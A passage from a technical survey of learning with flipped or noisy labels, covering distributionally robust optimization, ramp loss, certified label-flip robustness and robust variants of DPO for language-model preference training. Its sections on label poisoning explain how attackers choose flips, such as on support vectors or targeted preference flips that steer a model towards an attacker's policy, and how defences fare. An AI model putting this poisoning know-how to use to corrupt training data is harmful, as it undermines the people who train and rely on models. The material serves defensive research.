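The second set also included networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested on 19 kinds of image corruption. In a comparison of all 32 combinations of five techniques, the error rate was 24.8% for ordinary training and 25.1% for smoothing alone. Worst-case inputs and Mixup together reduced it to 18.1%, and adding smoothing reduced it to 15.7%. Retraining with five random seeds confirmed the size of the effect. The error rate was 24.6% for ordinary training, 17.8% for all five techniques with relaxation as the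 label treatment, and 16.2% when smoothing replaced relaxation.

The choice of validation data had an even larger effect on some corruptions. For images with added noise, the joint search had error rates of 36% to 49% across three runs when it chose settings using clean images, and 20% to 24% when it used the other kinds of corruption. Training time also affected the results. With 25% wrong training labels, Mixup beat ordinary training by 7.2 points after 180 passes through the data, but by only 1.9 points when validation data determined when to stop each run. Most of the 7.2-point advantage came from training the ordinary network for too long.

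### The missing test of pessimistic labels

In the second set of experiments, the joint search included smoothing or relaxation in 48 of its 108 selections on CIFAR-10 and in 3 of 6 for the reward model. These counts are only a rough guide, because the accompanying text describes different selections. Hanselle and colleagues left the pessimistic label loss out of this search and reported no separate result for it in the first set of experiments, so its benefit remains unmeasured.

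They explain that this loss would apply to labels that shift at deployment, which does not happen in their benchmarks. Whether labels shift is debatable for the reward model. Annotators who judge harmlessness may reject a response that annotators who judge helpfulness would prefer, such as detailed instructions for something dangerous. The same pair of responses can then have opposite labels in training and testing, which is the kind of change a pessimistic label loss is meant to cover.

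## Labels flipped in the training data

A pessimistic label loss prepares a model for labels that change after training. If the training data already contains wrong labels, guarding against the worst case usually pushes the model towards fitting them.

### The order of moves

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference between pessimistic and optimistic objectives to who moves first. In DRO, nature moves after the learner, who therefore prepares for the worst. With contaminated training data, nature has already moved, and the learner can try to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues call the set of plausible clean distributions the rectification set, $\mathcal{R}$, and the learner solves

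$$\min_\theta \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0 on four examples, and the last one is mislabelled. A pessimistic learner that reweights examples under a KL penalty with $\lambda = 1$ weights each in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}}$, which puts about 85% of the weight on the mislabelled example. An optimistic learner uses $e^{-\text{loss}}$ and puts 2% there. The weighted loss is 2.57 for the pessimistic learner and 0.25 for the optimistic one, compared with an ordinary average of 0.90. If there are only two labels, the correct label of the last example has a loss of about 0.05, so the average loss on clean labels is 0.16. The optimistic learner's weighted loss is the closest to this value, while the pessimistic learner's next training step will mostly fit the wrong label.

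The optimistic approach can also be wrong, because a correctly labelled example of a rare kind may also have a loss of 3.0, and it would get the same 2%.

This kind of optimism can produce a classical estimator, the median, as Blanchet and colleagues explain using a result by Jiang and Xie. To summarize numbers $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ by one value $\theta$, the learner minimizes $\sum_i w_i(\theta - \xi_i)^2$ and may choose any positive weights with $\sum_i 1/w_i = n^2$. For a given $\theta$, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances $|\theta - \xi_i|$. Substituting them turns the objective into the square of the average distance, which is smallest at the median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, equal weights give the mean, 22, and optimistic weights give the median, 3.

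Optimistic problems are usually non-convex and need a well-chosen rectification set. Blanchet and colleagues describe such a set for estimating the mean of light-tailed data when an adversary has contaminated a share $\epsilon$ of the data. It contains only distributions whose mean barely changes when a small part of the probability is removed. The resulting error grows like $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, the best achievable rate.

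A finite label-flipping cost $\kappa$ does not correct labels that are already wrong. In robust logistic regression, a mislabelled example with a margin of $-3$ contributes a loss of 3.05 whether $\kappa$ is 2 or infinite, because the adversary maximizes the loss and flipping the label back would lower it.

### What the worst case still guarantees

The worst-case loss still bounds the clean loss if the ball is wide enough. If an attacker has flipped a share $\alpha$ of the labels, flipping them back has a transport cost of $\alpha\kappa$, so a radius of $\alpha\kappa$ is sufficient. For 10% wrong labels and $\kappa = 2$, this radius is 0.2. But a ball of this radius also contains distributions with a further 10% of the labels wrong.

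A newsletter might occur many times in the training data, with 90% of the copies labelled "legitimate" and 10% labelled "spam". If up to 10% of the labels may be wrong, the true share of "legitimate" labels is between 80% and 100%. Under cross-entropy, a pessimistic learner gives "legitimate" a probability of 0.8, an ordinary learner 0.9 and an optimistic learner 1. The table shows their losses for three possible values of the true share.

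| True share of "legitimate" labels | Pessimistic (0.8) | Ordinary (0.9) | Optimistic (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.362 | 0.325 | infinite |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.545 | infinite |

The pessimist's loss never exceeds 0.500, so the guarantee holds. But if every "spam" label is an error, the pessimist does worse than a learner who ignores the problem. The optimist is exactly right in that case, but can be arbitrarily wrong if some recipients do regard the newsletter as spam. Optimism is therefore justified only when there is reason to believe the minority labels are errors.

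### Resistance from a bounded loss

A pessimistic method can withstand flipped training labels even if its uncertainty set contains no label changes at all. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, set the cost of changing a label to infinity and minimize the worst-case zero-one loss of a linear classifier. In the dual formula, each example contributes $\max(0, 1 - \lambda d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the distance to the decision boundary, or zero if the classifier is wrong. Rescaling the weights changes no prediction, so they choose the scale at which $\|w\|_* = \lambda$. The margin of a correct example then equals $\lambda d_i$, and the training problem becomes

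$$\min_w \; \epsilon\|w\|_* + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min\big\{1,\; \max(0,\, 1 - m_i)\big\}.$$

The function in the sum is the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. An example with a margin of $-5$ has a hinge loss of 6 and a ramp loss of 1. The ramp loss is also flat at that margin, so moving the boundary slightly towards a badly mislabelled example doesn't reduce its loss, whereas it would under the hinge loss.

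Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is uncapped, and the ramp loss, which is capped. They generated 10,000 training examples with ten features, where the sign of the first feature determines the true label. They then altered about 5%, 10% or 15% of the data by relabelling positive examples as negative and moving them further from the true boundary. On 100,000 clean test examples, the hinge-loss classifier's error rate rose steeply with the share of flipped labels, while the ramp-loss classifier's was much more stable. Both had the same penalty on the weights, so the cap on the loss explains the difference. The test favours the ramp loss, because mislabelled examples far from the boundary are the ones that an uncapped loss handles worst.

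This resistance comes from the zero-one loss and does not require label flips in the set. An example that is already misclassified contributes a loss of exactly 1 for any value of $\kappa$. Logistic regression lacks this protection with or without label flips in the set.

The ramp loss is non-convex, so an algorithm could stop at a poor solution. In ten dimensions, with no flipped labels, 1,600 training examples were enough for all 20 random starting points to lead to the same solution in every trial. For linearly separable, spherically symmetric data, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that there is only one stationary point.

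### Contamination and shift together

A model may face both wrong training labels and a later shift in the distribution. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, which Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee proposed in 2023, accounts for both with a single larger set of distributions. The adversary may change a share $\epsilon$ of the probability and also move probability within a Wasserstein budget $\rho$. The set contains the test distribution if at most a share $\epsilon$ of the training data is contaminated and the test distribution is within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the clean training distribution.

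Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, accept that this guarantee is valid but find it unsatisfactory. The bound on the excess loss depends on the dimension of the data, so it can be very loose for inputs with many features. They also prove that as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the method focuses on the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the data with the largest losses. For the four losses above and $\epsilon = 1/4$, it would drop the 0.1 and average the rest to get 1.17, whereas a robust statistician would drop the 3.0 and get 0.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is better suited to outliers in the test data.

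DORO, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues proposed in 2021, treats the training data optimistically and deployment pessimistically. It considers every way of keeping a share $1-\epsilon$ of the training data, computes the worst-case loss under reweighting for each, and uses the smallest. In the example, it drops the loss of 3.0 and, at $\lambda = 1$, gives weights of 30%, 33% and 37% to the other three. Both the selection and the reweighting depend on the size of the loss, so if a rare group is hard to classify, the selection may discard the examples that the reweighting was meant to protect. Li and colleagues add that the theory covers the exact minimizer of the DORO objective and doesn't guarantee that the proposed algorithm comes close to it.

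Their own method treats contamination and shift separately. An attacker inspects a clean sample and replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the input-label pairs with arbitrary ones. The test distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the clean distribution. For classification, the transport cost of changing a label is infinite, so the shift can change only the inputs. For linear models with a convex loss of bounded slope, this shift only adds a norm penalty, as in regularized regression. The remaining problem is to minimize the average loss on the clean examples without knowing which ones are clean.

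The algorithm repeatedly estimates a weighted average of the clean inputs, in which each example's weight depends on its label and current margin. It uses a robust estimate instead of the ordinary average. If the inputs have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, an attacker who controls a share $\epsilon$ of the data can shift this estimate by only about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For example, placing 1% of the data $10\sigma$ from the mean moves the average by $0.1\sigma$ and adds about $\sigma^2$ to the variance. Points further out would raise the variance enough to be detected.

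Li and colleagues prove that, given roughly $d/\epsilon$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the solution's worst-case loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $\|w^*\|\sigma\zeta\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the contaminated fraction of the data, $w^*$ is the optimal weight vector and $\zeta$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Reducing the contamination from 4% to 1% halves this bound. To use the method, a designer would have to estimate $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ and the distance from the starting point to $w^*$. The method protects against flipped labels in training but not against label changes after deployment.

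### Down-weighting suspect examples in neural networks

*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) introduces ANTIDOTE, a method for neural networks that reweights the training data within an f-divergence ball to lower the loss. Their earlier approach to adversarial examples instead raises the loss. With the KL divergence, ANTIDOTE uses the optimistic exponential weights and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. With α-divergences, examples whose loss exceeds a threshold have no influence. The threshold moves during training, so the network can use a discarded example again later.

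They prove that this can recover the true labels. Suppose that each input has its correct label with probability $1-r$, that every wrong label is less likely than that, and that some model in the class predicts all the true labels. Dropping all the wrong labels and scaling up the rest requires a divergence of exactly

$$\delta = r f(0) + (1-r) f\Big(\frac{1}{1-r}\Big),$$

which is $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$ for the KL divergence, or 0.22 for 20% noise. With this radius, the true classifier reaches a loss of zero. Any other classifier agrees with a smaller share of the noisy labels, so reaching zero would require discarding more of the data than the radius allows.

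This argument assumes unlimited data, in which every input appears with both correct and incorrect labels. In a real training set, most inputs appear once, so a large network can also reach zero loss by memorizing every label, including the wrong ones, without discarding anything. The objective is equally low for both solutions. ANTIDOTE's success therefore depends on the order in which networks learn during training. They tend to fit the clean labels first, so the wrong ones still have high losses when the reweighting begins to suppress them.

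Birrell and Ebrahimi tested the method on CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors. The errors in the last row of the table replace a label with that of a similar class, such as "truck" with "automobile". The third column gives the best result among 14 other loss functions designed for difficult or noisy data. All figures are percent accuracy on clean test images at the end of training.

| Wrong training labels | Cross-entropy | Best other loss | ANTIDOTE |
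|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| 20%, random | 75.5 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| 40%, random | 58.5 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 60%, random | 39.2 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| 80%, random | 19.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| 40%, similar class | 75.3 | 79.4 | 84.6 |

Other losses achieve most of ANTIDOTE's improvement over cross-entropy. ANTIDOTE's lead over them is largest when labels are confused between similar classes, although such errors violate the theorem's assumption that every input has the same error rate. On CIFAR-100 with 40% errors of this type, its accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 48.5% for a strong recent alternative and 41.2% for cross-entropy. The lead nearly disappears on CIFAR-100N, where human annotators supplied the labels and got about 40% of them wrong. There, ANTIDOTE reached 62.2% and the best alternative 61.8%. ANTIDOTE adds only about 7% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

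In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a term to an existing loss. For each example, they compute a confidence margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. Within each batch, they set a threshold at the margin below which a chosen share of the examples fall, typically 10% to 20%. The added term rewards larger margins, mainly for examples above this threshold. In robust logistic regression, by contrast, the adversary's label flips penalize the largest margins.

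On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels and the threshold set so that 15% of examples fell below it, more than 78% of those examples were mislabelled once training had settled. The filter was effective but incomplete, because it caught wrong labels on only about 12% of the data (78% of 15%) and missed those on the other 8%. Across three image datasets and four base losses, the extra term raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, with gains between 0.02 and 3.4 points, and it did not reduce accuracy when all labels were clean. Shi and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any kind of label noise, but it applies only to the examples on which the model is confident. It also includes a term for the distance between the noisy and clean label distributions, which does not shrink with more data.

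### Deliberate label poisoning

In label poisoning, an attacker chooses which training labels to flip so that the resulting model performs badly. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the data and the learning algorithm and can change a limited number of labels but no inputs. Because the harm arises through training, measuring it requires determining how the model would change if retrained on the altered labels. The adversary in DRO instead alters the data used to evaluate a fixed model.

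Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, explain why minimizing the loss under the worst $k$ flips is a poor defence. For a support vector machine, those flips change the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary, as in the logistic regression program when the adversary flips labels. These errors are easy to spot, and an attacker does more damage by flipping the support vectors, the training examples that determine where the boundary runs. The attacker also wants to cause errors on test data, and the training loss is only a proxy for those errors.

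Their defence, FLORAL, therefore gives the attacker a different goal from the learner's. A support vector machine assigns each training example a number between 0 and a fixed limit $C$ that measures its influence on the boundary. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The algorithm ranks the examples by influence and takes the top $B$.
2. It flips the labels of $k$ of these at random, with $k$ much smaller than $B$.
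3. It takes one gradient step on the machine's training objective with the flipped labels, then adjusts the influences so that they satisfy the usual constraints.

FLORAL often flips the labels of influential examples, which should keep the decision boundary from depending on a few labels. Bal and colleagues also report that it neutralizes labels poisoned before training began. This is plausible with two classes, because flipping a poisoned label restores the correct one.

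The theory guarantees only that training converges to an equilibrium between learner and attacker if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and takes small steps. It does not limit the test error or certify robustness to any number of flips, so the evidence for protection is experimental. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned labels substantially reduced its accuracy. FLORAL kept a higher accuracy, and its advantage over other defences held as the number of flips grew. They also tested FLORAL against three label-flipping attacks from earlier work.

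Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a proof for each prediction. Imagine flipping every training label independently with probability $q$, training a classifier on the result, classifying one test input, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the majority vote. If the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, no change of up to $r$ training labels can alter the prediction, as long as

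$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The reason is that random flips make two training sets harder to tell apart. If the sets differ in $r$ labels, the KL divergence between their randomly flipped versions is $r(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. A majority of $p$ can become a minority only if this divergence exceeds $-\frac{1}{2}\log(4p(1-p))$. The table gives the number of flips that the formula certifies.

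| Flip probability $q$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 25 | 80 | 137 |

More random flips give a stronger certificate for the same majority, but they also make large majorities harder to obtain. The formula holds for any learning algorithm, so it can greatly understate the robustness of a particular one. Suppose a classifier predicts the more common of 100 training labels, all of which are "legitimate". An attacker needs 50 flips to produce a tie. With $q = 0.4$, the majority is $p = 0.973$, and the formula certifies robustness to only 13 flips.

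Training thousands of classifiers for each prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear least squares, where the score of a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels. Because the random flips are independent, a standard inequality gives a lower bound on $p$ without any sampling. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, whereas one based on sampling would hold only with high probability. For images, they apply the linear classifier to features from pretrained networks.

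The certificate also applies when an attacker has already flipped some labels. If the training set differs from the clean one in at most $r$ labels, the prediction is the same as the clean labels would have produced, though it may still be wrong. On Dogfish, a task of distinguishing dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, 81.3% of test predictions were both correct and certified against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, without any attack, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate and the undefended one 99.1%.

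## Flipped preferences in language-model training

In preference data for language models, each example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. A flip swaps the two answers. It can come from a careless click or an attacker, but an annotator with different tastes would produce exactly the same record. A flipped preference is therefore less clearly wrong than a flipped label in a dog-versus-fish dataset, where the photograph shows a dog or a fish whatever the annotator writes.

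### What a flip does to the loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a reward $r$ and assumes that an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A reward advantage of 1 means a preference probability of 73%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ on such data without a separate reward model. It compares $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before preference training. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $a_w$ and rejected answer $a_l$, the margin and the loss are

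$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid x)}\right], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

This is the logloss again, so a flip turns $m$ into $-m$ and raises the loss by $m$, as in logistic regression. During training, each pair pushes the model towards the recorded preference with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. At a margin of 2, a correct pair pushes with strength 0.12 and a flipped copy pushes the opposite way with strength 0.88, so one flip cancels about seven correct copies.

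The two strengths always add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this fact for log-linear models, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the text, apart from a normalizing term. In these models a given flip changes the gradient by the same vector throughout training, so an attacker can work out in advance which flips do the most damage.

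### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips independently with a known probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Their method, rDPO, replaces the loss on each recorded pair with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} \;=\; \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier proposal by Eric Mitchell, instead applies label smoothing, which gives $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$. This is the same as the worst-case label loss when the margin is positive. cDPO therefore penalizes large margins, while rDPO rewards them to undo the drop in confidence that noisy labels cause.

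The reward applies to wrong labels too. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, rDPO subtracts $2m$ from the loss, so if a flipped pair occurs only once, a flexible model can lower its loss without limit by fitting the wrong label ever more confidently. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by bounding the model's parameters. They acknowledge that flipped pairs produce larger gradients in the wrong direction than under DPO, and rely on correct pairs being more common. They show that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%.

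The researchers tested rDPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. The training set had 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The set-up suits rDPO, because the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where the true error rate is unknown, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the initial model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

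### Reweighting pairs: worst case or best case?

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, which doesn't require a flip rate. Its loss is

$$-\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}\Big),$$

where $\beta'$ controls how unequal the weights are. They present this as distributionally robust optimization against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". But the formula weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so pairs with a high loss count for less. The reweighting is optimistic. A worst-case version would have the opposite sign in the exponent and in front of the logarithm. Yang and colleagues make the same observation.

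In the paper's own example, a correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2 and 0, which lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2. An adversary would instead double the weight of the flipped pair and give the correct pair none, raising the total to 2.0. Wu and colleagues also state that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under a nearby distribution, up to an error that vanishes with more data. This bound can't hold for every distribution in the ball, because the ball includes the unweighted data, whose average loss in the example is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

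Optimism is still a sensible response to wrong training labels. At the default $\beta' = 1$, the weight $e^{-\ell(m)}$ is $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, so training maximizes the average of these probabilities. For a pair with a margin of $-4$, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.98 under DPO but, before normalization, only 0.018 under Dr. DPO. The ramp loss protects a linear classifier in a similar way.

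Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Preference accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks the same way the annotator did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one the annotator chose.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
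| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO came first in every column. However, its win rate was five points higher with 40% flips than with none, while its accuracy fell by more than seven points. More wrong labels should not produce better answers, so the win rates probably reflect something besides resistance to flips. The paper takes the gain without added flips as a sign that the original dataset contains errors, but a better-regularized objective could also explain it.

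### Training against the worst distribution

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic in the usual sense of DRO and aim for a model that still works when its users' preferences differ from the annotators'. Each training example is $z = (x, a_1, a_2, y)$, where $y$ records which answer won. The uncertainty set is a ball of radius $\rho$ around the empirical distribution, defined by the Wasserstein distance in WDPO and the KL divergence in KLDPO.

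Both sets cover the label as well as the text, but the KL ball only reweights recorded pairs, so its adversary can't flip the label of a pair that was judged only once. KLDPO weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss, so pairs with higher losses get more weight, whereas Dr. DPO gives them less. At $\tau = 0.05$, a pair with a loss of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.7. Mislabelled pairs that the model hasn't fitted have high losses, so they will dominate training.

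The definition of WDPO works for any metric, so its adversary can flip labels in principle if the metric gives a flip a finite cost $\kappa$. The algorithm, however, replaces the worst case with the average loss plus a penalty,

$$\rho\,\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This approximation applies to the Wasserstein distance of order 2 with a radius of $c/\sqrt{N}$ for some constant $c$. Flipping a share $s$ of the labels then requires $s\kappa^2 \le c^2/N$, so the adversary can flip at most $c^2/\kappa^2$ labels, however large the dataset. If margins are bounded, these flips raise the average loss by an amount of order $1/N$, the same order as the error that the approximation ignores. In practice, WDPO protects against small changes to the text's representation but not against flipped preferences.

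The experiments nevertheless change labels. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text, then evaluated it with rewards that shifted towards anger, which can reverse the label on the same pair of answers. DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as the rewards shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and outperformed it. KLDPO can become robust to such a shift only through training pairs in which the answer with the less favoured emotion was preferred.

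They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences generated by a reward model and tested it on general benchmarks. Compared with DPO, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks contain no preference labels, so the gains may mean that KLDPO damages existing abilities less, which is useful but different from robustness to changed preferences.

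### Comparing the methods on the same flips

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared all of these methods except cDPO. They used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs whose flips change the gradient most, or on pairs chosen to steer the model towards a target policy. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels, so lower is better. "Penalized DPO" adds a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. "Trimming", their proposal, deletes the 30% of pairs with the largest potential effect on the gradient, without guessing which labels are wrong.

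| Method | No flips | Random | Largest effect | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

(With no flips, the trimming method deletes nothing. If the defender wrongly expects 30% flips, it scores 0.018.)

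rDPO was clearly best under random flips, the case it assumes, but far worse than plain DPO under the targeted attack. In a log-linear model, its correction is a constant push along the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. Random flips only shorten this average, so the correction restores it. Targeted flips bend it, and the correction amplifies the error. Dr. DPO fails for another reason. If the flipped pairs agree with each other, the model can learn them first, and then the correct pairs have the high losses and lose their weight.

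No attack had much effect on the two pessimistic methods, although neither tries to repair labels. But even without flips, they were about 0.09 away from the clean policy, and penalized DPO showed a milder version of the same pattern. Much of their stability probably comes from keeping the model near its starting point. The study is also limited evidence about language models, because its policy is a linear function of 384 text features and it measures similarity to DPO, not answer quality.

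In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with some preference labels flipped at random. Their method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a reliability $w$ and models the probability of the recorded label as $w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$. Setting $w$ to 1 uses the label as recorded, 1/2 ignores it and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough. They compared RW-DPO with *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates how likely each pair is to be clean, flipped or tied and blends the corresponding losses. The table shows the win rate against DPO trained on clean labels, as judged by a reward model.

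| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even when given the true flip rate, rDPO recovered only part of the loss. The other two methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, beat DPO on clean labels at every flip rate. Luo and colleagues measured how well these two methods find the flipped pairs. With 10%, 20% and 30% flips, 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, as if it had chosen pairs at random. RW-DPO did better, with 26% to 51%, but it flagged only about 30% of the flips. Since both methods also helped when there were no added flips, regularization again seems more likely than detection of flipped pairs to explain most of the gain.

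### Is a disputed preference an error?

Honest disagreement limits how well any method can identify flips. Luo and colleagues consider a pair with a single annotation and assume that flipped and correct labels are equally common. Even if the true margin $d$ is known, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is exactly the share of people who prefer the less popular answer. If 30% of people prefer answer B, the test is wrong 30% of the time. Classifying 20,000 labels without error would require margins of around $\log 20{,}000 \approx 10$, where only about one person in 20,000 would disagree with the majority.

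Most of the experiments above create flips artificially or take labels from reward models, and the rest use human labels with an unknown error rate. None tests the methods on recorded disagreement between annotators, although such disagreement is common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six language models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking. A training method could therefore override many individual judgements without visibly changing a small leaderboard.

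Carelessness explains some of the disagreement between annotators, but researchers have not found a simple way to separate it from other causes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked mouse movements to study how annotators read the answers. Rereading was associated with agreement, and longer, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement, but people who read less of an answer did not disagree more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people judge similar cases and found a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators to remove. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can also reflect ambiguous wording or different values, and that pooling judgements into one target hides acceptable alternatives.

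The effect of a flip-robust objective on a minority can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that for one prompt, 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, that the model can fit this prompt separately from others, and that the reference model produces both answers equally often. The last column uses $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

| Method | Estimated preference for A | How many times as often the model produces A as B |
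|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 52% | 2 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 62% | 130 |
| DPO | 70% | 4,800 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 83% | 9.8 million |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 100% | no limit |

DPO estimates the 70/30 split correctly but still nearly eliminates the minority's answer, because the odds of producing A are the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, here $(7/3)^{10}$. rDPO treats part of the minority as noise. Dr. DPO maximizes $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, where $q$ is the estimated preference for A, so $q$ always ends at 100%, as in a majority vote. This is the right answer if the 30% are mistakes, but it discards real preferences if they are honest judgements.

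KLDPO protects minority preferences, but it would protect careless clicks just as well if they made up 30% of the labels. Hanselle and colleagues trained reward models on judgements of helpfulness and tested them on judgements of harmlessness. Their work shows why a designer may want that protection even when every label is sincere.

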